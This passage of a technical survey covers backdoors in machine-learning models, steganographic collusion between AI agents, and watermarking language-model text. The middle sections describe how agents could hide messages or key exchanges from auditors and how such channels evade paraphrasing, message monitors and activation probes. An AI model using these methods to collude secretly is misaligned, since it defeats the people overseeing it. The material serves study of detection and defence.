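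Reaching a leaf at depth k fixes k bits, so the leaf receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. Suppose x* reaches depth k in the original tree and depth k* in the backdoored one. Because the trees disagree on x*, they also disagree on every input that matches x* in all the bits fixed by either leaf, which is at least a share 2^(−k−k*) of inputs. This share cannot exceed ε, so at least one of the two leaves must be deep. The original tree's leaf is unlikely to be deep, because x* is random and a tree with few leaves sends few inputs to deep ones, so the backdoored tree's leaf is probably deep. For trees with 1,000 leaves and ε of one in a trillion, a defender who rejects inputs that reach depth 20 or more raises a false alarm at most about 0.1% of the time and misses the trigger at most about 0.1% of the time.

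This check takes as long as evaluating the tree once and needs no random examples, whereas algorithms that learn such trees generally need a number of examples at least proportional to n. This difference does not prove that learning the trees is infeasible. Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn decision trees from uniformly random examples alone.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it examines how the model reached its answer, as this one does. Other mechanistic defences may be hard to find. For a formula built from AND and OR gates, a defender might look for a gate receiving a combination of values that is very rare on random inputs. Thomas Read's counterexample is a formula that differs from "xₙ₋₁ AND xₙ" on a single input, yet each of its gates receives every combination with probability at least 1/8 on random inputs. It is not known whether an efficient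 defence exists for circuits of logarithmic depth.

### Correcting a program that is sometimes wrong

A defender can also correct the model's answers instead of trying to recognise triggers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues build on techniques from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. In their introductory example, a program P should add and subtract numbers modulo n, but it gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of its inputs.

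To find x + y without knowing which inputs P gets wrong, the user picks a random number u, has P compute x + u and y − u, and then has P add the two results, so that u cancels out. If n = 1,000, x = 370, y = 580 and u = 812, the correct intermediate results are 182 and 768, which add up to 950, the same as 370 + 580. P gets all three additions right about 61% of the time, since 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. The user repeats the procedure with new values of u and takes the majority answer. For large n, 101 repetitions reduce the error rate from 15% to about 1%, and 501 reduce it to less than one in a million.

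The correction works because the errors are scattered at random. Suppose an attacker makes P wrong whenever its first number is 370. With n = 1,000, this affects only one input in a thousand, but every attempt to compute 370 + 580 this way fails, because the first query always contains 370. For the correction to resist an attacker, each query has to look like a random input on its own. A model that is accurate on random inputs must then answer most of the queries correctly, wherever the attacker put the errors. Smoothing differs mainly in that every query is close to the input under attack.

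### Replacing the model with a clean one

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor as any malicious way of choosing one model from among all those that are accurate enough, which covers secret lists as well as triggers. A defender removes the backdoor by *canonicalisation*. Each task has a fixed distribution of clean models, such as those honest training would produce. Whatever model the attacker supplies, the defender's procedure must output what is essentially a random draw from this distribution. The resulting model may still be wrong about a particular input, but the attacker cannot have chosen the mistake.

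The procedure requires the supplied model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a random sample of labelled data. It also requires the correct answers to have a suitable structure, which the defender usually has to assume. Unless the procedure uses fewer resources than training a model from scratch, the defender might as well train a new one.

One suitable structure comes from Fourier analysis. Any function of n bits, written as +1s and −1s, is a weighted sum of *parities*, which are products of some of the bits. A function is τ-heavy if each weight is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits are τ-heavy for a reasonably large τ. If inputs are uniformly random and the correct answers are close to a τ-heavy function, the defender can produce an entire clean model. The defender first queries the supplied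 model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which lists the parities with large weights, and then estimates the weights of those parities from new labelled data, without using the supplied model.

The attacker can influence the result only through the list, but the accuracy requirement determines what is on it. With τ = 0.3, suppose both the supplied model and the τ-heavy function have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)² = 0.0025. Each weight in the supplied model is then within 0.1 of its value in the τ-heavy function. Parities that belong on the list therefore have weights of at least 0.2 in absolute value in the supplied model, and all others have at most 0.1. A cut-off between these values gives the same list for every model the attacker could have supplied. The result is statistically close to a clean model, so this guarantee requires no cryptographic assumption and holds against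 attackers with unlimited computing power.

The method requires a very accurate model in the case where it is most useful. For functions of degree log n, which combine parities of at most log n bits, the method takes polynomial time, while a standard learning algorithm takes time of order n^(log n). Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such functions from random examples. But the weights of these functions can be as small as 2/n, and for yes-or-no answers the proof then requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)², or 1/(36n²). With 1,024 input bits, the supplied model could make only one mistake in about 38 million inputs.

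### Correcting one answer at a time

A *global* procedure such as the Fourier method produces a whole model, while a *local* one returns a clean answer for a single input x*, which can take much less computation. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give local procedures for numerical answers that are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs, when the inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region.

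For a linear function, the defender draws a random point x and a second point x′ on the line that runs from x* through x to the edge of the region. The defender then fits a straight line to the model's answers at x and x′ and reads off its value at x*. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional corrupted answers. A simpler method, adding the model's answers at a random point u and at x* − u, can fail because the second point depends on x*, so the attacker may have corrupted the answer there. That point may also lie outside the region.

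The difficulty is that x′ must also be uniformly distributed over the region, and picking it uniformly along the line does not achieve this. If the region is a ball of radius 1 centred at x*, half of the points picked that way would be within ½ of the centre, but only 2⁻ⁿ of the ball's volume is that close. The correct method places both points far from x* and usually near each other, so extrapolating to x* magnifies small errors in the two answers by a factor of order n.

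If the supplied model is within δ/(20n) of the correct answer on most inputs, where n is the number of input variables, the theorem guarantees an answer within δ of a fixed, clean function at every input x*, with a negligible chance of failure. For example, with 50 input variables, an answer accurate to within 10 points requires a supplied model accurate to within 0.01 points on most inputs. The procedure needs no labelled data and its number of queries does not depend on n, whereas learning the function from scratch requires a number of examples at least proportional to n.

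The attacker can decide exactly where the answer falls within the margin δ. A second version removes this control on average, so the expected answer is exactly right. It assumes that the noise in the true data is not malicious, and it uses some labelled data to estimate the bias the attacker introduced. Errors then grow by a factor of order n^(9/10) instead of n. This is only a modest improvement. Ignoring constants, the factor for 1,000 variables falls from 1,000 to about 500.

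For a polynomial of degree r, the defender queries the supplied model at r + 1 points on a line through x* and fits a one-variable polynomial to the outputs. Learning such a polynomial from scratch takes n^Ω(r) examples, while this method again needs none. But the errors grow by a factor of order (nr²)^r. For a cubic in 50 variables, this factor is about 90 million, ignoring constants, so the supplied model would have to be almost perfect on most inputs.

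### When there is no structure to use

None of these procedures uses the model's weights. Their only advantage over learning from scratch is that the defender can query the supplied model on chosen inputs, so they help only where choosing the inputs helps. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that it does not help for a function whose answers are random and unrelated, because each query reveals the answer to one input and nothing about any other. For such a function, a procedure that uses k labelled examples and q queries does no better than a learner with about 2(k + q) examples, even if the supplied model answers every query correctly.

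A 2009 theorem by Feldman extends the problem to structured functions. It implies that if a procedure has to work for every distribution of inputs, queries again give it essentially no advantage over random examples. The positive results avoid this by fixing the distribution, which can make queries much more useful than random examples. For example, learning a parity from noisy random examples is the LPN problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm easily finds the parity by querying a mostly correct model on inputs of its choice.

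### Can mitigation succeed where detection fails?

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares mitigation with detection. In its setting, the developer is honest and the threat comes from users who craft inputs to make the model fail. The developer trains a model f on labelled examples and gives it to the attacker, but may keep some information private. The attacker sends back a batch of inputs. A detector must flag the batch if f makes too many errors on it. A mitigator may instead supply its own answers, and fails only if it raises no flag and those answers contain too many errors. Both must let ordinary inputs through.

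For classification, where each input has one correct answer, a task allows detection if and only if it allows mitigation. A detector becomes a mitigator by returning f's answers together with its flag. In the other direction, a detector can run the mitigator and flag the batch if the mitigator's answers differ from f's on too many inputs. This works because f and the mitigator usually agree on ordinary inputs, where both are usually right, but must disagree whenever f is wrong and the mitigator is right. The conversion uses little extra time or data, although the error bounds get a few times worse.

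Gluch and Goldwasser do not claim this equivalence for backdoors, because a dishonest developer changes the problem. The comparison of answers still suggests how a bank could use a clean classifier obtained by one of the oblivious methods. If it disagrees with the original classifier about an application, the bank can have a person review that application. This would not contradict the undetectability theorems, because the bank would be reacting to a submitted input.

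For generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers, disagreement proves nothing, since two good language models usually answer the same prompt differently. Detection still yields mitigation, but the converse fails. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible and detection is not. Their proof makes three cryptographic assumptions:

- Strongly unforgeable signatures exist.
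- There are short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check.
- There is an identity-based form of fully homomorphic encryption, which allows anyone to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it and gives each recipient a separate key.

In the constructed task, every question has a difficulty level k and contains a proof that whoever wrote it knew k different signatures on the same message. A valid answer must prove knowledge of at least ⌊√k⌋ more signatures than the question did. Nobody can forge signatures, so a model can get new ones only from its training examples, and a model trained on K examples can answer questions only up to about level K. Level k occurs with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so ordinary users almost never ask a question that is too hard for the model. Half of the questions are encrypted, and the model answers those without being able to read them.

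To defeat any detector, the attacker starts with a question at level 1 and uses each answer as the next question, since answers have the same form as questions. The model fails after a number of rounds proportional to √K, which is at most about 200 rounds for K = 10,000. The attacker then encrypts the question that the model could not answer and sends it. Half the time, the attacker sends an ordinary unencrypted question instead, so the mixture matches normal use. The detector cannot distinguish an encrypted hard question from an encrypted easy one. The identity-based encryption is necessary because the attacker has to check the model's answers to encrypted questions. Each encrypted example in the data comes with a decryption key for some other recipient, and the attacker uses one of these keys, which the detector almost certainly lacks.

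Without trying to distinguish the questions, the mitigator collects about √K new examples, combines their signatures with those it kept from training, and answers questions up to a level about 2√K higher than before. The attacker cannot extract a question that hard from f, because f contains finished proofs, which reveal nothing about the signatures used to make them. The defense also requires that the attacker have access to fewer examples than the developer used. Otherwise, the attacker could write harder questions without f.

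The mitigator could just as well have collected the additional examples during training and kept them secret, as the paper acknowledges. Its advantage therefore comes from withholding a slightly stronger model than the one the attacker could study. A company that offers a model through an interface could do this, but one that publishes its best model in full has no stronger model to withhold. The task is also artificial, and the theorem does not show that questions of this kind exist for real language models.

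### What each theory lets the attacker choose

The three theories reach different conclusions partly because they give the attacker control over different things.

| | Who sets the data and correct answers | Who builds the model | Who picks the input under attack | What the defender must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Attacker | Attacker, after seeing the trigger | Chance | Recognise the trigger |
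| Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | Nature, within a known family | Attacker | Attacker | Give an answer free of the attacker's influence |
| Gluch and Goldwasser | Nature, for a known task | Honest developer | Attacker, after studying the model | Flag the input or answer it correctly |

The first two theories make nearly opposite assumptions. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose even the correct answers, so the defender cannot rely on any fact about the world and is protected only by the randomness of the trigger. The defender reads the model's description but sees no correct labels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker target any input, but they assume that the true answers have a structure the attacker cannot control. Their defender uses only queries to the model, plus labelled data in some constructions.

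The bank's situation is closest to the second row. Its supplier may be malicious and applicants choose what to submit, but neither determines which borrowers repay. To use these theorems, the bank would have to know that repayment is close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a Fourier-heavy function. Its applicants would also have to be spread uniformly over the possible inputs, which real applicants are not. The voting defence does not require such conditions on the data, and the bank could use it against a secret list if the supplier had chosen the favoured applicants at random, but a supplier who is paid to favour particular people does not choose them that way.

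## Can reading agents' messages rule out secret communication?

Suppose the bank uses an AI agent to negotiate with loan brokers' agents. A compliance officer with transcript access reads every message to check whether the bank's agent is secretly leaking customer data or agreeing to favour certain applicants. Researchers call this secret collusion. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that passes insider investment information to a user while its visible answers remain ordinary and helpful.

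Cryptographers have studied the officer's problem since 1984, when Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who plan an escape through letters that a warden reads and can stop. The prisoners must therefore hide their plan in letters that look innocent, a technique called steganography.

### What counts as undetectable

Christian Cachin gave the information-theoretic definition in 1998. Let P be the distribution of honest messages and Q the distribution of messages with hidden content. Cachin measures the difference between them by the relative entropy

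D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

The scheme is ε-secure if this value is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero, since the two distributions are then identical. The warden's task is therefore to test between two statistical hypotheses. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the definition to AI agents in this way.

Cachin's definition covers auditors with unlimited computing power. By Pinsker's inequality, an auditor who reads m independent messages has an advantage of at most √(mε ln 2 / 2). If ε is a millionth of a bit, the advantage from one message is at most about 0.0006, and the auditor needs at least 720,000 messages to reach 0.5.

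Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn gave the computational definition of secure steganography in 2002. It requires messages with hidden content to be computationally indistinguishable from honest ones, so it guarantees secrecy only against efficient auditors.

Both definitions compare messages with an honest distribution, which a real auditor may not know. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this comparison is circular for the written reasoning of language models, because the auditor would have to know which samples contain hidden content in order to collect honest ones. This is a problem for detectors but not for impossibility proofs, which can assume the auditor knows the honest distribution and show that the auditor still fails.

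### Why spare randomness is the resource

A language model usually assigns probabilities to several possible next words and picks one at random. Suppose an honest agent accepts an offer by writing "Agreed" or "That works" with equal probability. An agent with a secret to send can use an encrypted bit to choose between the two phrases. The bit looks like a coin flip to anyone without the key, so each phrase appears as often as before. If the agent always had to write "Agreed", it could hide nothing in that reply, because any other wording would stand out.

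Entropy measures how much a message can vary. It equals −Σ p log₂ p over the probabilities p of the message's possible versions, so eight equally likely versions give 3 bits. Messages that hide information with perfect security have the same distribution as honest ones and therefore the same entropy, which limits how much they can hide. Undetectable watermarks use the same randomness.

*Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange*, by Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir (2026), shows that if two agents share a secret key that they use for only one conversation, they can hide a second conversation that uses nearly all the entropy of their honest messages. The paper is listed in the *Accepted Papers* (2026) of FOCS, a leading conference on theoretical computer science.

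### Agents that share no secret

A shared key is hard to arrange between agents that belong to different companies and have never interacted. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir prove in their main theorem that two agents can hold a hidden conversation without starting from a shared secret, and that its transcript is computationally indistinguishable from that of an honest conversation.

The auditor in this theorem cannot change the messages, but it has the full description of both models, knows the method the agents would use to communicate secretly, and sees their private contexts, such as their instructions and documents. It lacks only the agents' random choices. A compliance officer would rarely know this much, so the theorem still applies to an officer who studies the models or reads the prompts.

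The agents start by agreeing on a key in public. Key exchange, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced in 1976, lets two strangers compute a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot feasibly work out. Here the exchange must also look like part of a normal negotiation, whereas ordinary key exchange is not hidden. An auditor with unlimited computing power could recover the key from the transcript, so this guarantee can only be computational. The proof assumes that a form of LPN is hard, which has long been studied but not proved.

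The theorem requires very little entropy in the messages. It uses min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely message. If the most likely wording has probability ½, the min-entropy is 1 bit. Earlier proofs for agents without a shared key required the min-entropy of each message to grow with the security parameter, so they don't cover short, predictable replies. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir require only that enough of the messages have at least some constant min-entropy. The messages can be short, and each can depend on everything that came before.

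As with backdoors, the theorem shows only that an undetectable method exists, not that existing agents use one. Both agents must also follow the same method, which need not be secret. The officer may still catch agents that collude carelessly, but finding nothing suspicious in the messages doesn't rule out competent collusion.

### Simpler schemes that an auditor can break

Messages with low entropy carry hidden bits unreliably. An agent that would honestly write "Yes" nine times out of ten cannot choose its wording freely without changing that frequency, so the receiver will misread a constant fraction of the bits. In ordinary key exchange, a single wrong bit usually leaves the two sides with unrelated keys.

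The usual remedy is an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy that an auditor who knows the method can look for. For example, suppose the agents sent every hidden bit twice and 10% of the copies were wrong. The two copies would agree 82% of the time. If the corresponding bits in honest messages behave like coin flips, they would agree only 50% of the time. In 100 pairs, the hidden bits would produce about 82 agreements, while honest messages would produce about 50 and rarely more than 60.

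The key exchange must therefore tolerate errors while every message in it looks random. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir also prove that more naive versions of this combination are either impossible or open to efficient attacks. An agent that improvised a scheme could thus easily choose one that an auditor can break, but the auditor would have to run the right test.

### Knowing the exact distribution is not enough

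A second group of results needs no cryptographic assumption, because the auditor lacks a different kind of information. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that reads private records and writes to an outside agent. The auditor has unlimited computing power and knows the exact distributions of the records and the messages. It does not know which record goes with which message, since revealing this would disclose the record.

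Suppose the record contains one private bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the honest agent uses two messages with probabilities ⅔ and ⅓. Pandey and colleagues prove that an agent could show the auditor exactly these frequencies while revealing anywhere from 0 to 0.459 bits about the private bit. To reveal the maximum, it sends the rarer message only when the bit is 1.

The maximum uncertainty grows faster than the number of messages. With two independent records and two messages, it is 1.394 bits if the agent sees both records in advance and 1.099 bits if it sees them one at a time. Both are more than twice the 0.459 bits for a single message.

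Checking that the agent does its job properly does not remove the uncertainty either. The auditor can determine the total leakage from the message distribution only if each possible value of the information the task needs fixes either everything else in the record or the honest message. In practice, records nearly always contain other information, so the auditor would have to meet the second condition by restricting the messages.

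Pandey and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model that routed simulated incident reports to one of 16 destinations. Each report contained a private bit that was irrelevant to the routing. A dishonest sender generated up to 16 candidate messages and used the bit to choose which one to send. An outsider who knew the decoding rule could recover the bit in all 8,192 test rounds. Routing accuracy was 98.60% with the dishonest sender and 98.90% with the honest one.

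The researchers scored monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Monitors that examined message structure, spelling patterns or word predictability scored between 0.49 and 0.50. A monitor given the selection rule scored 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on groups of 16.

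That monitor succeeded because the honest messages already depended slightly on the private bit. In a balanced case, the theory predicts that choosing among k candidates changes the message distribution by (1 − 2⁻ᵏ) times this dependence. So the less an honest agent's messages depend on the bit, the harder it is to detect a dishonest agent. A second dishonest sender was designed to preserve the honest distribution. It revealed the bit in 97.7% of rounds, and the same monitor scored only 0.540 against it.

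An auditor who could match records to messages would detect both of these senders, because their messages depend on the private bit far more than honest senders' messages do. But if the sender and receiver share fresh key bits, even the joint distribution of records and messages can match that of honest senders. This is closer to the setting of Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, where the auditor sees the private contexts and still fails.

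### Rewriting and restricting messages

These theorems cover auditors who only read messages. An auditor who controls the channel can have another model paraphrase each message before delivering it, which destroys signals hidden in the exact wording. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) reviews the evidence on this defence. In a 2023 study by Roger and Greenblatt, paraphrasing limited the hiding schemes they built to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. But in later work by Mathew and colleagues, one-bit schemes optimised against paraphrasers still worked more than 90% of the time.

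Paraphrasing also can't remove information carried by the choice of what to say. If an agent can propose a meeting on Monday or Tuesday, a faithful paraphrase has to preserve the day, and with it any signal in that choice. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir's construction tolerates noise, but it still might not survive paraphrasing, because an auditor who rewrites messages can introduce far more errors than the agents planned for.

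A stricter auditor can reduce the number of possible messages. In the routing task, the only useful content is the destination, so Pandey and colleagues replace each message with a standard form of the route it names. The receiver makes exactly the same decisions as before. If the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for each correct route, the information that the replaced message carries about it, measured in bits, is at most twice the routing error rate. On the test data this limit is 0.028 bits, and it holds even if the two agents share a secret key.

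The limit works because a sender giving a correct route has no choice about what to write. Only mistakes can carry information, and they are rare. But most negotiations have no single correct message, so requiring a strict form might remove what makes a language model useful. Small leaks can also add up, to as much as 28 bits over 1,000 messages if every message reaches the limit with a new private bit.

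Limiting how much information agents can leak may not limit the damage. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that agents with shared coordination resources can use a tiny capacity to send the facts that matter most. For example, a single bit could tell a trader whether a takeover will happen. The auditor therefore has to consider which facts the agent knows as well as how much it can send.

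An auditor could also leave the messages unchanged and control the randomness used to generate them. The agent's operator would commit to a random seed before the conversation, and the auditor would later rerun the model with that seed to check that it produces the same messages. The auditor should help generate the seed, because otherwise the operator could try many seeds and keep a convenient one. The auditor also needs the agent's true context and a way to reproduce the original computation exactly. Passing this check shows that the declared model wrote the messages, but a model that its developer trained to hide information would also pass. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a related method intended to certify limits on covert signalling.

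### Watching how the partner reacts

Hidden messages are useful only if they change what the receiver does. Anwar and colleagues therefore compare the intended receiver with a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. They measure how much a message improves each agent's performance on a chosen task and call the difference the steganographic gap. If a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 40% to 70% and the sentinel's from 40% to 45%, the gap is 25 percentage points.

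The method needs no sample of honest messages and can in principle detect even perfectly secure steganography. But the auditor must choose a task on which the hidden content helps, and the sentinel must be comparable to the receiver. A weaker sentinel might benefit less even from an open message, which would also produce a gap.

Denamganaï uses the partner's own task instead. The auditor takes the partner's logged prompt, paraphrases one message in it, and measures how much the partner's actions change. The auditor repeats the test with a fresh copy of the same model that has the public history but not the partner's private instructions or notes. Paraphrasing an ordinary message should affect both in the same way, but if a code is hidden in the wording, only the partner should react.

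The experiment used a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all played by the language model DeepSeek v4-flash. In some markets, the first letter of one seller's messages signaled to another seller whether to hold or lower its price. Each of the five conditions had 10 markets, and the auditor replayed 40 decisions per condition.

The score was the change in the partner's actions minus the change in the outsider's, both measured by total variation distance. It was 0.59 with the code alone, 0.48 when the seller also openly stated an intention that agreed with the code, and 0.53 when the stated intention disagreed with it. In the three conditions without a code, it was between −0.10 and −0.01. A language model that read only the speaker's messages reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets. Another that read every seller's messages wrongly flagged 9 of the 10 markets without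 collusion.

Besides transcripts, the auditor needs the partner's prompts and a copy of its model to run the test. The test also assumes that the colluders don't know about it and that their code is in the wording of messages, not their meaning. A hidden conversation that spreads information over many messages and tolerates errors would probably be harder to catch, since changing one message might not change what the partner decodes. The test cannot detect collusion that needs no messages, such as when sellers with a joint reward keep prices high.

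### Looking inside the agents

An auditor with white-box access can also train a probe on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes and generates text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) score each agent with a probe and combine the scores to judge whether any subgroup is colluding.

Their benchmark, NARCBench, has 50 committee discussions for training and two sets of unfamiliar tasks. In one set, colluding agents play blackjack and pass on the card count through table talk. For each of four open models, the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on this game without training on it. Monitors that read only the transcript could not tell collusion from honest play when given no examples. Even with examples, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

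No single way of combining the agents' scores was best on every task. Rose and colleagues also tested collusion that emerged without instructions, where the probes transferred only partially. In one such environment, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so the transcripts would have helped an auditor very little.

Detectors may score well on familiar collusion because they pick up the instruction to collude. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, note that in such benchmarks every colluder has received this instruction and no honest agent has. They ran 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, including some with agents that received the instruction and refused it. The NARCBench probe, trained as published, scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers. Their rebuilt version of another published detector flagged 88%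 of colluders and 85% of refusers.

They then trained two better probes, one to separate colluders from honest agents and refusers, and the other only on agents that had all received the same instruction and chosen freely whether to follow it. The first three rows of the table give AUROC on the committee task for individual agents.

| | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
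|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers, instruction present | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders against refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choice: joiners against refusers | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Collusion attempts caught at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

The first probe relied mostly on the instruction, since removing the instruction from the context left little separation. The probe also flagged 59% of the discussions in which agents received the instruction but never acted on it. The second probe shows that activations contain some information about the decision itself, though it missed more than half of the attempts. The probes also scored 0.995 on agents whose colluding goal came from fine-tuning instead of an instruction, but the training itself might leave traces that a probe can detect.

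Testing detectors after the committee had voted also inflated their scores. The rule "flag any vote for the colluders' option" reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but could detect nothing before it. For language models that read the discussion, AUROC was 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. In 57% of attempts, no colluder had publicly argued for the colluders' option before the vote.

AUROC also doesn't show how many false alarms an auditor would face. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are collusive. A probe that catches 86% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate gives 86 correct alarms and 999 false ones. NARCBench's figures for a 1% false-alarm rate come from one of its two sets of unfamiliar tasks. Mohsin and Rahman point out that this set has at most a few dozen honest episodes, so a single false alarm puts the rate above 1%. They also describe an experiment by Das and colleagues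 in which colluders were less likely to trigger a fixed alarm after learning that a probe was monitoring them.

Activations help detect the kind of hidden conversation Vaikuntanathan and Zamir describe only if the network itself does the hiding. If a separate program chooses among the network's suggested words, the activations depend only on the network's weights, its context and the visible text. The auditor in the theorem already has all of these and could compute the activations itself, so a probe on them adds no information. The auditor would have to inspect the program that picks the words.

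Some agents may pass internal states directly to one another instead of exchanging readable text. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) studies such agents. A transcript auditor can read only their final actions. The platform that connects the agents can still inspect the internal states, but it has to record them first.

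## Can a watermark be made impossible to remove?

Steganography can also help auditors. A company that runs a language model can hide a signal, called a watermark, in everything the model writes, so that anyone with the right key can recognise the text. A bank with the key could check whether an applicant's letter explaining a missed payment came from that model.

Researchers have proved three results about watermarks that are easy to confuse:

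- Without the key, no efficient observer can tell whether a model's text is watermarked.
- A watermark can survive a limited number of changes to the text.
- No watermark can survive every attacker who may rewrite the text freely as long as its quality stays the same.

All three depend on assumptions, but they don't contradict each other, because they concern different attackers.

### Hiding a watermark from everyone without the key

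*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines undetectability with a version of the auditing game. A tester can send any prompts to two systems, choosing each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. One system is the original model, and the other is either the same model or its watermarked version. The tester may know everything about the model and the watermarking method except the key. The watermark is undetectable if every efficient tester has only a negligible advantage over guessing in telling whether the second system is watermarked.

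An undetectable watermark cannot noticeably lower the quality of the text. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, points out that if an efficient measure of quality gave watermarked text a lower score, a tester could use it to win the game. The survey adds that the guarantee can only be computational, because an observer with unlimited time could collect enough answers and try every possible key.

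This is another hardness result for auditors. Without a company's key, a regulator cannot check whether the company watermarks its models' text as required. The company can easily solve this by sharing the key.

The construction changes only where the model's randomness comes from. Suppose the model writes its text as bits, and the next bit should be 1 with probability p. An ordinary program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and writes 1 if u ≤ p. The watermarking program does the same but computes u with a keyed pseudorandom function.

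Someone with the key can recompute each u and score the text. A bit scores ln(1/u) if it is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. In text that has nothing to do with the key, the average score is 1 per bit. In watermarked text, small values of u tend to go with 1s and large values with 0s, so the expected score rises to

1 + ln 2 · H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the choice in bits. The detector does not need to know the prompt or the model's probabilities.

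The watermark's signal is weak when the model has few real choices of words. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich et al., 2025) puts the entropy of realistic text at about one bit per word. If the program encodes each word as 17 bits, the watermark adds about 0.69 to the expected score of each word, while the total score of W unmarked words varies by chance by about √(17W). The total added score reaches five times this variation after roughly 900 words. A more compact encoding of common words would reduce the number of words needed, but no undetectable scheme can mark an answer that the model would always give in the same words.

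The values of u must also differ between answers, since otherwise a tester could send the same prompt twice and get the same text. In Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme, the program therefore writes the start of each answer with true randomness, until that passage is almost certainly unique. It then computes the remaining values of u by applying the pseudorandom function to the passage and the current position. The detector tries every possible opening passage. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist.

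A variant of this watermark survives cropping because it restarts the process throughout the text. The watermark is much less resistant to editing, because changing one word in an opening passage changes every value of u computed from that passage, and the detector can no longer reproduce the original values.

### Codes that look random

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, addressed this weakness by introducing pseudorandom codes. A pseudorandom code produces bit strings, called codewords, that no efficient observer can distinguish from random strings without the secret key. Someone with the key can recognise a codeword even after many of its bits have changed.

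In their construction, the secret key is a list of parity checks. Each check names t of the n positions in a codeword, and the bits in those positions must add up to an even number. The encoder picks a random string that satisfies all the checks, then flips some of its bits at random. The detector counts how many checks still hold. About half of them hold in an unrelated string, but if a share η of a codeword's bits is wrong, each check holds with probability

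½ + ½(1 − 2η)ᵗ.

When each check covers t = 10 bits and 10% of the bits are wrong, 55.4% of the checks hold. Out of 10,000 checks, that is about 5,540 instead of 5,000, and chance alone would shift the count by only about 50. Shorter checks tolerate more errors. With 30% of the bits wrong, the surplus almost disappears for 10-bit checks, but three-bit checks would still hold 53.2% of the time.

Shorter checks are also easier to find, because an attacker can try every set of t positions in about nᵗ attempts. Christ and Gunn let t grow in proportion to log n, so this search takes more than polynomial time but much less than exponential time.

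The security proof uses LPN to show that noisy codewords look random. The code also has a public key that lets anyone produce codewords but not detect them. To show that the public key does not reveal the checks, the proof either assumes that LPN is hard even for algorithms that run for about 2^√n steps, or adds the *planted XOR* assumption that nobody can efficiently detect a few short parity relations hidden in a random matrix.

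The program watermarks text by using the bits of a codeword to guide the model's choices. Suppose the model would write 1 with probability 90%. The program always writes 1 if the codeword's bit is 1, and writes 1 with probability 80% if the codeword's bit is 0. Since the codeword looks random, the overall probability of writing 1 remains 90%. But the written bit differs from the codeword's bit 40% of the time, so the embedded codeword already contains many errors before anyone edits the text.

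Making a watermark tolerate errors requires stronger assumptions than hiding it. Garg, Gunn and Wang (2025) proved that black-box reductions to almost all generic cryptographic tools cannot establish the security of a pseudorandom code that tolerates a constant share of random errors. One-way functions suffice only if the tolerated share shrinks towards zero as codewords get longer. For a constant share, the proof has to use the structure of a particular problem, such as learning parity with noise (LPN).

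### How many edits a watermark can survive

Christ and Gunn's watermark survives cropping and a constant fraction of random substitutions and deletions. The watermark can tolerate error rates approaching one half when an attacker flips bits independently at random. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) proves that no watermark for binary outputs of fixed length can do better. Flipping each bit with probability one half replaces the text with random bits, so the detector can no longer find the watermark.

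Real editors do not make changes at random, and they both insert and replace words. A single insertion shifts everything after it, so the parity checks test the wrong positions. An earlier code by Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra could handle a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, but it needed far more entropy per word than ordinary text has.

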